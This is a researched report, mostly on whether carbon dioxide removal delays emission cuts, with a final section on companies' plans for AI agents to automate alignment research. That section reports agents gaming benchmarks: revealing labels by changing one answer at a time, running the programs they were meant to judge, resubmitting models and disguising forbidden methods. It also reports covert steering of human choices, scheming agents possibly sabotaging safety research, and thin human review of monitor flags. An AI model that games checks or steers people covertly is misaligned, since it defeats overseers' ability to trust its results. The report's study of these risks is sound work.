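In the most direct experiments, researchers tell some people about removal and then compare their support for climate policy with other people's. Campbell-Arvai, Hart, Raimi and Wolske (2017) ran such an experiment online with 984 American adults. They hypothesized that people might relax because removal sounds like a solution, or might worry more because the need for it shows how bad the problem is. Learning about some kinds of removal made climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for emission cuts.

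The University of Chicago presented this as showing that removal poses a risk to emission cuts. But the effect was indirect. The information affected support by changing people's sense of threat. Such an effect can exist even when overall support barely changes, because the same information may raise support in another way.

The same four researchers, including Hart and Campbell-Arvai, later found a much weaker effect. In two experiments published in 2022, they tested whether it depended on also telling people about the damage from climate change. One experiment used a national survey on energy and the environment, and the other compared four groups given different combinations of information. In most results, learning about removal had no effect. The national survey suggested a possible very small fall in support, but this depended on whether the analysis allowed for people's political views.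 The researchers also found no sign that learning about removal made people more worried. Information about climate damage did make people feel more threatened, which raised their support for policy. Hart concluded, in the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support* (2022), that communicators should not be overly concerned about discussing such technologies.

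A much larger experiment measured what people did rather than what they said. *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement* (2022) reports a test on about 340,000 Facebook users, some of whom saw messages about removal or about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The messages mostly made people neither more nor less likely to support a large American environmental charity. A sample that size should have revealed any practically important effect on this behaviour, but supporting a charity is only a rough stand-in for supporting a carbon tax.

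Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) ran two experiments using games with real money, though the games concerned solar geoengineering, not removal. They found "no evidence people engaged in moral hazard" in either experiment (quoted in Baiman, 2022), as players invested the same amount in emission cuts in every condition. However, players who had to make policy decisions expected others to invest less in cuts, which made them less willing to use geoengineering.

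Recent work on public opinion has found little sign of complacency. *Removing carbon, governing deployment* (Scott-Buechler, 2026) surveyed 1,488 American adults and found that most saw removal as a complement to other climate measures. They expected policies that support removal to reduce the country's fossil fuel use and increase its use of renewable energy. This is reassuring about the public's intentions, but it could also make it easier to delay emission cuts, because voters who assume that removal comes with cuts may not notice if a government offers removal alone.

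Survey answers on this subject are also fragile. Bellamy, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2026) report in *Perceptions and communication* that few people know much about removal, so the opinions they express may change easily. In his book, Wagner counts about 30 surveys on solar geoengineering and moral hazard, most of which found some moral hazard, but notes that people without strong views tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. The same person may agree both that geoengineering might weaken the case for emission cuts and that it might strengthen it.

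The larger problem is that these studies test members of the public, who influence national targets, company plans and coal plant closures but do not decide them. A participant who reads a few paragraphs in an online survey is in a very different position from a minister whose officials have a scenario showing that slower cuts are compatible with 2°C. Still, if few people have heard of removal and, as the null results suggest, those who hear of it barely change their minds, public complacency is unlikely to explain much of the delay so far.

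### Government and company plans

Decisions by governments and firms are harder to study, and researchers disagree about what would count as evidence. Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature in *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* and found that deterrence is widely recognised in modelled scenarios. But conclusions about the real world depend on whether a study looks at individuals or at political and economic structures. They argue that studies of individuals define deterrence too narrowly by leaving out the industries and institutions that promote removal.

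Markusson, Buck and colleagues, in *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, bring together several case studies of such institutions:

- In Denmark, biochar has a surprisingly large role in climate policy. This allows industrial farming with large numbers of animals to continue, although it is uncertain whether biochar can grow fast enough.
- European Union rules let countries use carbon taken up by land and forests to make up for emissions from other sectors, such as transport.
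- In Switzerland, it is open to interpretation which emissions are too hard to eliminate, and policymakers say little about this.
- Petrochemical companies describe direct air capture as a future source of carbon for plastics, which spares them from planning to make less plastic.

In Denmark, as Markusson and colleagues point out, delay could result from many separate decisions to promote biochar, each of which may be sincere.

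The cases show that real plans rely on removal where they could have relied on emission cuts. This means higher emissions if the net target would have been the same without removal, but the target might have been weaker. If Denmark had been unable to count on biochar, it might have reduced its herds faster, or it might have kept them and adopted a weaker target. Biochar has delayed emission cuts only if Denmark would have reduced its herds faster. If Denmark would have weakened its target instead, biochar has not raised emissions but has let Denmark promise more, which is a problem if the biochar never arrives.

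None of the case studies can distinguish between these possibilities, because none includes a comparison country that faced the same pressures without the prospect of removal. The cases are all European, and some describe delay that could happen but has not yet had time to. The British market for biochar credits, for instance, had barely developed because there were no agreed standards for measuring the carbon.

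CSSN's *Attractions of delay* (2021) describes nine workshops held by McLaren and Markusson, where stakeholders discussed futures that included mitigation deterrence. Workshops like these can reveal mechanisms that researchers have missed, but they cannot show how likely deterrence is, because participants start by assuming it.

Some researchers have nevertheless stated the causal claim as settled. A 2020 briefing from Lancaster University, where researchers developed much of the work on deterrence, states that assumptions about removal in climate models have "already undermined" policymakers' sense of urgency. The history of how BECCS entered the scenarios makes this plausible, but establishing it would require evidence of what policymakers would have felt and done without those assumptions.

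### The case against the moral hazard frame

Jebari and colleagues argue that "moral hazard" leads people to ask the wrong question about removal, though they do not deny that removal could weaken emission cuts. An insurer has to decide whether to offer a policy, and on what terms, knowing that customers will take less care. A government has many more instruments. If supporting removal would weaken emission cuts, the government can also tax carbon or regulate power stations to counter the effect. So even if removal alone would cause some delay, a government might still be right to support it.

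Those who object to the moral hazard frame also think it presents a false choice, because the world will almost certainly need both emission cuts and removal. Critics of removal who repeatedly describe it as a possible substitute for cuts may make substitution seem more available than it is. Jebari and colleagues call the frame "itself a moral hazard".

Under a proposed frame called risk-response feedback, researchers estimate the effects of a whole package of policies, including how people respond to it. For example, a sea wall may make people feel safe and emit more, or it may remind them of climate change and lead them to emit less. The net effect depends on the size of each response and on what else the government does at the same time.

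The proposal is sensible and compatible with much of what the critics want. McLaren also says that his results are not a reason to stop research on removal, and Jebari and colleagues support his idea of separate targets for removal and emission cuts. *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* (Ampah, Jin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that removal could either prolong fossil fuel use or bring net zero forward, depending on how governments design the policy.

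However, governments can both cut emissions and pursue removal, but they may not. The scenarios that relied on BECCS also included large emission cuts, which governments have not made. Jebari and colleagues also suggest that people would be less likely to relax if they saw geoengineering as a way to buy time for emission cuts. Seeing removal that way could easily have the opposite effect, because later removal buys time in a cost-minimising model by allowing emission cuts to be delayed. Jebari and colleagues' claim that talk of moral hazard encourages delay also has no more direct evidence than the claim they criticise.

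Wagner and Zizzamia argue that the effect can run in reverse, which they call an "inverse moral hazard". People who hear about geoengineering may decide that it will not work, that it is crazy and immoral, or that climate change must be very serious if scientists are considering it. Any of these could increase support for emission cuts. Wagner's book describes an experiment in which about 600 participants could spend part of their payment on carbon offsets. Learning about solar geoengineering did not reduce what they spent, and Wagner thinks it may have increased it.

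This is more convincing for solar geoengineering than for removal. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere sounds alarming, unlike planting trees, and Hart and colleagues looked for the same reaction to removal but did not find it. Wagner's book also describes how many environmentalists in the 1990s, including Al Gore, dismissed adaptation to climate change as a distraction from emission cuts. Adaptation is now an ordinary part of climate policy, so a worry about distraction can fade, but nobody knows whether emissions would have fallen faster if governments had ignored adaptation.

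### How well the causal claim stands

It is firmly established that cost-minimising models cut emissions much more slowly now when they can use removal later. It is also fairly clear that governments and companies count on removal in their plans, since countries pledge net reductions and the European cases show what some of those pledges leave in place.

The evidence that the promise of removal has raised actual emissions is much weaker. The experiments on the public mostly find little or no effect. The case studies cover more relevant settings but have no comparison group. A stronger test would compare the emissions over time of similar companies or countries, only some of which were allowed to count removal towards their targets. None of the studies here does this.

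The promise of removal has probably done more so far to make targets look achievable than to slow emission cuts, because most of the delay has causes that predate the promise. Its effect on emissions could grow as net-zero dates approach. Governments that planned on removal will then have to find extra cuts, pay for the removal or abandon the target, and those that waited will have fewer years left to cut.

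## What climate researchers and governments changed in response

Researchers have proposed remedies for most of the faults in the scenarios, and some governments have adopted parts of these remedies. The models, which are the easiest to change, have changed the most. Laws have changed less, and the carbon removal industry that the scenarios rely on has barely started to grow.

### A ceiling on warming

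Targets that apply only in 2100 made overshoot attractive to cost-minimising models. In 2019 Rogelj, Huppmann and colleagues, in *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal*, pointed out that the resulting scenarios imply a contradiction, namely that the best way to hold warming to a given level is to exceed it for a while. They proposed replacing the target for 2100 with three settings that modellers choose before the run:

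- *The year of net zero.* Warming peaks at about this time.
- *Total emissions until that year.* This determines how high the peak is.
- *Net-negative emissions afterwards.* This determines how fast the temperature falls, if it falls at all.

Suppose the world emits an average of 15 billion tonnes of CO2 a year from 2021 and reaches net zero in 2060, which is within the range they explored. The total of 600 billion tonnes adds about 0.27°C of warming at the IPCC's best estimate. After that, the temperature stays level if the world remains at net zero, and falls by about 0.05°C a decade if people remove 11 billion tonnes a year more than they emit. The peak is the same in both cases because the model cannot use removal after 2060 to offset extra emissions before it. For the same reason, the discount rate has little influence on the main climate outcomes.

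The ceiling does less to limit reliance on removal before warming peaks. Because it applies to net emissions, a scenario may still rely on removal to reach net zero, and warming would peak higher if that removal failed. When Rogelj and colleagues ran their model without any carbon capture and storage, it found no solution.

Nine modelling teams then ran both designs side by side and published the results in 2021. With a carbon budget of 500 billion tonnes, the scenarios with the old design reached net zero 5 to 15 years later and peaked 0.08–0.16°C higher. In scenarios for 1.5°C, the ceiling lowered near-term world economic output by 0.5–4.8%. By 2100, however, output was typically about 1.2% higher than under the old design, because the world did not have to pay for a large clean-up. Which design is cheaper overall depends on the discount rate. Avoiding overshoot was cheaper in most scenarios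 at rates below about 2%, which is close to the 2–3% that Emmerling and colleagues recommend.

In these runs, the world still removed between 5 billion and more than 10 billion tonnes a year at net zero. Limiting warming therefore does not limit how much removal a scenario uses. The economist Massimo Tavoni made a similar point in June 2026 at a Milan conference of more than 260 removal researchers, as Keating (2026) reported for Carbon Brief in *Experts*. Tavoni found no significant relation across scenarios between the amount of removal and the size of the overshoot, partly because some scenarios without net-negative emissions use a lot of removal to cancel remaining emissions.

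The new design also came late for the 1.5°C target. The lowest peak that the nine models could reach was 1.4–1.7°C if strong policies started in 2020, and 1.6–1.9°C if countries only carried out their pledges until 2030. Emissions have kept growing since, and Tavoni noted that all the new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling exceed 1.5°C. Half of them later return to it. Modellers who want to show a route to 1.5°C therefore have to assume net-negative emissions again. The ceiling remains useful for higher limits such as 2°C.

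### Separate targets for cuts and removals

Governments mostly promise net reductions, so outsiders cannot tell in advance how much of a target will come from cuts and how much from removal. Separate targets for cuts and removals, each with its own amount and date, would make a shortfall in one visible even if the other went well.

Researchers at Lancaster University developed the proposal from interviews and workshops in 2018 and 2019 with 80 people, including officials, business people and campaigners, from nine countries. Every group raised or broadly endorsed some form of separation. In the researchers' farming example, farmers who have to reach net zero might store carbon in their soil and keep producing as much beef. If they had to minimise emissions first, governments would have more reason to encourage people to eat less meat, and the freed land could grow plants for carbon removal.

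Under the proposal, companies could not use carbon removals to meet their obligations in existing carbon markets. If a government allowed them, it would lower the market's limit on emissions by the amount of removal it expected, so the removals would be additional to emissions cuts.

Setting separate targets for emissions cuts and removals has drawbacks. Companies that cannot count removal against their emissions have less reason to pay for it, and buyers are already scarce. Methods such as BECCS also become harder to account for, because they involve both emissions and removals. The researchers thought the benefits far outweighed these problems. The World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, also recommends that countries set separate targets in their long-term climate strategies.

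Few have done so. The Paris Agreement does not require countries to state how much removal their targets contain, as Lamb and colleagues point out. According to Keating, only the European Union has put a binding, quantified removal target into law, and that target covers only forests and other land.

### The European Union's limit on removals

The clearest legal limit on removals is in the *European Climate Law* (2026), which the EU adopted in 2021 and amended in March 2026. The law requires net emissions in 2030 to be at least 55% below their 1990 level, and no more than 225 million tonnes of net removals can count towards this target. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, said the limit was meant to ensure sufficient emission cuts before 2030. The limit matches the amount of carbon the European Commission expected land to take up under existing commitments, so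 governments could not make smaller emission cuts by promising more forest.

The EU's separate target for land is 310 million tonnes in 2030. The extra 85 million tonnes would help the climate but would not count towards the 55%. This is close to what the advocates of separate targets wanted, but it applies only to the EU as a whole. A country whose land takes up more carbon than its target requires can use the surplus to cover a shortfall in its national emission cuts. Carbon Market Watch (2026), a campaign group, objects that fires, floods or logging can release this carbon, whereas a cut is permanent.

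For 2040, the amended law has no limit on removals.

| | 2030 rules | 2040 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Net reduction from 1990 | At least 55% | 90% |
| Removals that can count | Up to 225 million tonnes | No stated limit |
| Credits from other countries | None | Up to 5% of 1990 net emissions, from 2036 |
| Permanent removals in the carbon market | None | Planned, for emissions that are hard to eliminate |

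The law requires the Commission to reflect the "realistic contribution" of removals in its proposals, but does not set a number. The Commission must also ensure that other sectors do not have to make up shortfalls. The law keeps the rule that lets countries use surplus natural removals elsewhere. The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/667* (2026), which made the change, gives priority to emission cuts within the EU and mentions that the capacity of natural sinks is declining, but the preamble does not impose obligations.

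International credits can also substitute for emissions cuts at home. The European Commission describes the outcome as a domestic target of 85%, with up to 5% from international credits. That is two percentage points more from credits than the Commission had proposed, according to the European Parliament's *EU climate law*.

In July 2026 the Commission set out its plans for the carbon market, in which power stations, factories and airlines need a permit for each tonne they emit and the total number of permits falls every year. Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026) reports that the yearly reduction, which is due to be 4.4% from 2028, would slow to 3.7% in 2031–2035 and 1.7% in 2036–2040. Companies could also keep their free permits for longer and use international credits from 2036, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from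 industry* (2026). The Commission said it wanted to relieve industry, so the slower reduction is not evidence that removal deterred cuts. But it goes against what the advocates of separation wanted, which was a tighter limit if removals entered the market.

The plan may also offer too little incentive to scale up carbon removal, as Brazzola, Tenkhoff and Sultani argue in *Die Integration der CO2-Entnahme in den Emissionshandel der EU* (2026), published by a Berlin research institute. The reform is not yet law, and Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported in November that changes to it were putting the 2040 target at risk.

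No one knows whether the 2030 limit has led to deeper cuts. Governments might have cut as much without it, and the 2030 results are still years away.

### Keeping removal for the hardest emissions

Many scenarios used more land and plant material to remove CO₂ than the world could sustainably supply. They also used removal to offset emissions that people could avoid fairly easily. *Safe scale-up of CO₂ removal is needed to tackle hard-to-abate emissions*, part of the 10 New Insights in Climate Science review of recent research, gives the power sector as an example, because cost-effective alternatives to fossil fuels are readily available there. It recommends reserving removal for emissions that are hard to eliminate, such as those from livestock, international aviation and some heavy industry, and eventually for lowering the global temperature.

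Modellers can limit land and biomass use and still reach the same climate outcome. Rogelj and colleagues held net-negative emissions at about 4 billion tonnes a year and varied the energy system that produced them. The amount of carbon dioxide captured and stored varied fivefold between runs. Bioenergy use ranged from less than 100 exajoules a year, where they thought sustainability concerns could be limited, to more than 150, where concerns grow. Some of the strictest combinations had no solution.

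How strict such limits are in practice depends heavily on what each team considers sustainable, as the large amounts of BECCS in the 2026 scenarios show.

Reserving removal for the emissions that are hardest to cut has a similar weakness. Researchers usually define "hard to abate" by cost relative to other sectors, so some sector will always qualify, however cheap its options become. The European Climate Law uses the term in its 2040 rules without defining it there, which gives every industry a reason to apply for the label. 10 New Insights in Climate Science suggests limiting the term to sectors that also serve a critical need. It adds that lower demand could reduce emissions even in these sectors. For example, people could fly less.

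### Hedging

Hedging means cutting emissions in case carbon removal fails, while funding its development on the assumption that the world will need it. In model runs by Grant and colleagues, even a small chance that removal would fail justified fast emissions cuts.

Obersteiner's argument for building carbon removal anyway is that the world needs insurance in case the climate responds more strongly than expected. *10 New Insights in Climate Science* recommends a "preventive" capacity for this purpose, and Lamb and colleagues advise governments to treat the amount of removal in today's scenarios as a minimum.

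At $200 a tonne, such a reserve would cost $80 trillion if it had to remove the 400 billion tonnes at the upper end of Schleussner and colleagues' estimate. Who should pay is unresolved. If countries divided the removals according to their past emissions, the United States, the European Union and other industrialised countries would have to remove far more than they do in scenarios that minimise global cost.

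Governments could also be tempted to use the reserve early. Once the plants exist, counting their removals towards a net-zero target is cheaper than leaving them idle, but doing so would make the backstop a planning assumption again. A separate target for emission cuts would help prevent this, so hedging probably works only if the targets are also separated.

Hardly any government has planned for carbon removal beyond net zero. The European Climate Law aims for negative emissions after 2050 but gives no amount. Oliver Geden, a vice-chair of the IPCC's working group on emission cuts, told Carbon Brief that only Denmark has a net-negative target. Lamb and colleagues apply a stricter test and find that a few countries have declared an intention to go net negative but none has made a specific pledge.

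### Publishing the gap

For years, people outside the modelling teams could not easily see how far governments' promises of carbon removal fell short. Lamb and colleagues calculate this shortfall for the State of Carbon Dioxide Removal reports to help people judge whether pledges are sufficient and achievable, and whether countries rely too much on removal instead of deep emission cuts.

It is better at the first of these than the last. A government can narrow the gap by promising more removal, even if it cannot deliver it and does not cut emissions any faster. The researchers therefore also assess how credible the G20 countries' pledges are, and find that only a few have transparent and credible plans.

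The inputs are also uncertain. When Indonesia updated its climate pledge in 2025, it put its 2019 land-use emissions at 221 million tonnes, but the official inventory it had submitted less than a year earlier put them at 819 million. How much removal Indonesia appears to have promised depends on which figure researchers use as the starting point. The scenarios go out of date too. Those in earlier editions assumed that world emissions had peaked by 2020, so the researchers had to adjust them for what countries had actually emitted.

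Countries submitted new pledges in 2025, after two editions of the report had documented the gap, but none of the updates from the G20 and other large countries significantly increased planned removal. The IPCC will publish common methods for measuring removal in 2027, which should make pledges easier to compare. Geden called the task unusual because the IPCC has to write rules for removal methods that do not yet exist on a large scale.

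### Reliance without investment

None of these remedies adds capacity to remove carbon dioxide. The most serious finding is that, after BECCS entered the scenarios, the plans came to need billions of tonnes of removal while governments and companies did little to create the industry.

Edwards and colleagues find that financial support for removal is narrow. Removal companies receive about 3% of climate funding. Four companies account for 72% of the investment in removal companies, and the United States, Sweden and Denmark account for 85% of the public money announced for pilot projects. More than half of the research grants that count as removal funding went to projects with other stated aims, such as managing wildfires. Only about a third of countries mention novel removal in their mid-century strategies.

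These figures are better evidence of how the money is distributed than of how much there is. The industry's tiny output is stronger evidence that investment was small compared with what the scenarios assumed.

One explanation is the way researchers presented the scenarios. Experts interviewed by the Lancaster researchers said that graphs of net emissions hid the role of removal until the line fell below zero. Removal therefore looked like a task for after 2050, although the models used it much earlier. Even the REMIND scenario that had to meet its budget only in 2100 was expanding removal from 2030. To follow it, a government would have needed to start building a removal industry in the 2020s. Governments have come closer to matching the scenarios' slow emission cuts than their expansion of removal.

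Alternatively, most governments may never have planned on novel removal. Their pledges depend mainly on forests, and they may have agreed to temperature goals without asking what meeting them would require. If so, governments broke no promise to build novel removal, because only the scenarios relied on it. Both explanations probably apply, and in both, the target depended on an industry that nobody was responsible for creating.

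Removal is growing more slowly than the scenarios assumed because it has too few paying customers, but slow investment is not evidence that it cannot grow. Speaking to Carbon Brief at the Milan conference, Steve Smith of the University of Oxford compared removal to sewage treatment, which is also a public good. He thinks voluntary action is very unlikely to bring removal to billions of tonnes, so governments will probably have to create markets or impose obligations.

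### What researchers still dispute

The Milan researchers broadly agreed that the world needs carbon removal, but disagreed about how much it can achieve. Tavoni called a return to 1.5°C the "biggest Earth restoration project ever". Momme Butenschön, who models the oceans, presented results showing limits to what such a project could restore. The upper ocean would stay at about the same temperature for at least 30 to 40 years after the surface air begins to cool. The deep ocean would keep warming, losing oxygen and becoming more acidic throughout the century. His team wants to extend the simulations to 2300 to find out what happens later.

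Forests provide almost all of today's carbon removal, and researchers disagree about how far to trust them. According to Clemens Schwingshackl of LMU Munich, estimates of forest removal are uncertain by 20–30%. Giacomo Grassi of the European Commission's research centre said that national inventories cannot fully track removal because they count carbon uptake that people did not directly cause. In a model by Barbara Saget of the Paris School of Economics, forests are useful for the next few decades, but as they grow, more of their uptake replaces carbon lost in disturbances, and they become unreliable for offsetting emissions. This is a problem for the EU's 2040 rules, which let countries use surplus natural removals to cover emissions from other sectors.

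Experts also disagree about how to create demand for removal. Lucia Dora Simonelli of the Carbon Removal Standards Initiative wants to fit removal into existing policies rather than create a new removal policy. Geden sees a lack of strong demand signals, such as binding targets and government purchasing. These positions are compatible if governments can make existing policies require removal, as the EU is trying to do through its carbon market.

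Public support may matter as much as money. Livia Fritz of the University of Geneva surveyed more than 10,000 people in six countries and found that support for novel carbon removal methods rose when projects were not-for-profit or shared their benefits. Holly Buck of the University at Buffalo doubted that acceptance would be enough, because an industry of this size needs people who actively want it. In her survey of Americans, many considered returning to 1.5°C "fantastical and implausible".

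## The plan to have AI systems do alignment research

Companies that build advanced AI also plan to leave the hardest part of alignment for later, but they expect AI systems to solve it within years rather than decades. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the goal as aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. Leike moved to Anthropic and has since co-authored one of the main experiments on using AI for alignment research.

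### From one generation of agents to the next

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, set out a version of the plan based on proposals by Leike and others:

1. Build AI agents that can do practical alignment research, such as writing code, running experiments and looking for ways to make a model misbehave. Confirm that the agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
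2. Use the agents to gather evidence that the next, more capable generation is safe, and let them do more of the research each time.
3. Give the agents the main responsibility for the research once they outperform people at every relevant task.

Each round ends with a safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next generation is to be scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors. Proponents hope that each generation will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that the older agents can work out how to align it.

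A mistake in one round can undermine all the later ones, because a scheming agent could sabotage the research on its successors. If each assessment had a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one in ten generations would be about 18%.

The plan postpones the question of how to align and test systems whose work people cannot check. In May 2026 Bowkis and colleagues wrote that researchers could test their methods reliably only on models that are weaker than people and whose misbehaviour is often easy to spot. Agents that do not exist yet would do the research on stronger models, supervised by staff who may no longer be able to follow it.

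The main reason to accept this plan is a shortage of time. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) that if AI greatly speeds up work on making AI more capable, while alignment still depends on a small number of slow humans, the humans will probably run out of time unless companies slow down.

Carlsmith also compares the plan with people solving the whole problem without AI help. An AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the top human experts should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence on their own, they could therefore build the AI researcher first and use its help to do the rest. They might also be able to build the researcher even if they couldn't build the superintelligence on their own. This is a good argument that the plan is at least as promising as working without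 AI. It doesn't show that either approach would succeed, and he accepts that both might fail.

### What the companies say in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target date of March 2028 for the system the plan depends on, an automated AI researcher. The company aims for it to work under human supervision on both alignment and AI in general. It reports that it already has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, though, people had to steer the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

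OpenAI writes that automated research could help solve alignment. It admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that improves itself, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains why the company wants AI systems to help with alignment research. He sees the basic difficulty as generalisation, meaning whether a model that behaves well in the situations it was trained on will also behave well in new ones. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of this, and he thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. In the meantime, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring the reasoning that its models write out as they work. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. He believes no company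 has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Anthropic is less definite about how the plan would end. Its *When AI builds itself* describes several possible futures, including one in which AI systems design their own successors. How alignment would be solved in that future is one of the things the company is least certain about. The models might be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they found none. Otherwise, the rare misbehaviour of today's models might grow with each generation until people lose control.

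Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote that account, thinks there is a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. If Clark and OpenAI are both right about the dates, automated researchers might have less than a year to work on alignment before AI systems start training their own successors.

The two milestones are also close technically. OpenAI notes that an automated AI researcher can double as an alignment researcher, and a LessWrong commentary on *An Alien Mind* says that an alignment researcher looks very similar to a system that can improve itself. If the first step of the plan succeeds, the systems that the plan is meant to make safe would therefore probably arrive sooner. Lermen (2026) cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research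 as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

### How much the companies have handed over

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tracked how far companies have delegated their research and development to AI. Their figures come mostly from what Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen to publish, and cover all AI development, not just alignment research.

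Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in November 2026. By August, Claude also led 26% of the company's research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Work counts as led by Claude when AI agents do most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve.

AI systems also do most of the checking. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, so people read roughly one in a million of all records, or fewer. This would matter less if the monitors and the human reviewers were known to catch serious problems. Outside testers have planted faults to see what the monitors miss, but no company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

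People still make the major decisions, including which research to pursue and whether to deploy a model. The companies have not specified which of these decisions people will keep making however capable the agents become. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues suggest listing such decisions, which could include large training runs, deployments and any weakening of the oversight of AI agents.

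Having a person sign off on a decision may not leave people in control of it. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which people's AI agents had been covertly assigned to favour one option, and the people chose that option 86% of the time.

Anthropic has also tested how well its models choose research directions. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest the next step from the same point. In April 2026, a Claude model acting as judge preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the AI's suggestion won only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that the models were better at avoiding researchers' mistakes than at matching their good choices.

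### What automated researchers have achieved

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether agents can do useful alignment research now. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude agents a small version of the problem of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the agents have to train a stronger model on those labels so that it performs as well as if the labels had been correct. The score is the share of the gap that a method closes:

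*Gap recovered* = (strong model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

For example, if the weak model gets 60% right and the strong one would get 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspects it adapted the idea poorly.

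The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct labels. Others ran the programs they were supposed to judge.

The best evidence for the plan came in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the work from one puzzle to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy), seeking power, and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). For each kind, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, spend about 30 minutes training a small model with it, and share the result.

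Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure, and the agents never saw the test questions. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score about 34%, compared with 47% under an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

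The best methods improved behaviour on all ten failures. The improvement held on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and it mostly held in audits designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But some gains were modest. In side experiments on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23% to 29% of the gap to perfect behaviour.

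The agents also did better than people. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the failures, and gave each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favored the agents, because they could test and revise, and their result was the best of about 150 attempts, whereas the people submitted ideas without seeing how they performed. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's abilities.

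In a test closer to the plan itself, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had received some alignment training before Sonnet 5 started. Sonnet 5 was also improving the same audit score that the researchers reported, so this result had no separate check like the hidden benchmark in the main experiment.

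Chen and colleagues describe three ways in which the approach could break down:

- *Failures without benchmarks.* Some dangerous behaviour may be new, or too rare in weak models for anyone to have built a test. The agents then have nothing to improve.
- *Slow feedback.* Each trial took half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works for days. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.
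- *Cheating.* The researchers caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and some disguised a forbidden method. No confirmed case became a reported result, but the researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught, so the true rate could be higher.

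### Convincing and wrong without sabotage

Chen and colleagues chose their task partly because benchmarks clearly showed whether a fix worked. Most of the plan's later stages lack such benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues think that without them, AI-run research could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if no agent is scheming.

Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can safely measure how well an advanced system is aligned in the situations that matter most. Doing so would mean giving it the chance to cause serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real system, but experts can disagree and human judgement may be systematically wrong.

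Judging what the studies show together is also hard. Suppose ten studies all find no sign of scheming, and each had a 50% chance of missing it. If the studies were independent, a scheming model would pass all ten about once in a thousand times. But suppose they all rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and every study would therefore miss the scheming. A scheming model would then pass all ten about 10% of the time. Someone who initially thought scheming was as likely as not would be left with a risk of about 9% instead of 0.1%, even though every study was reported correctly.

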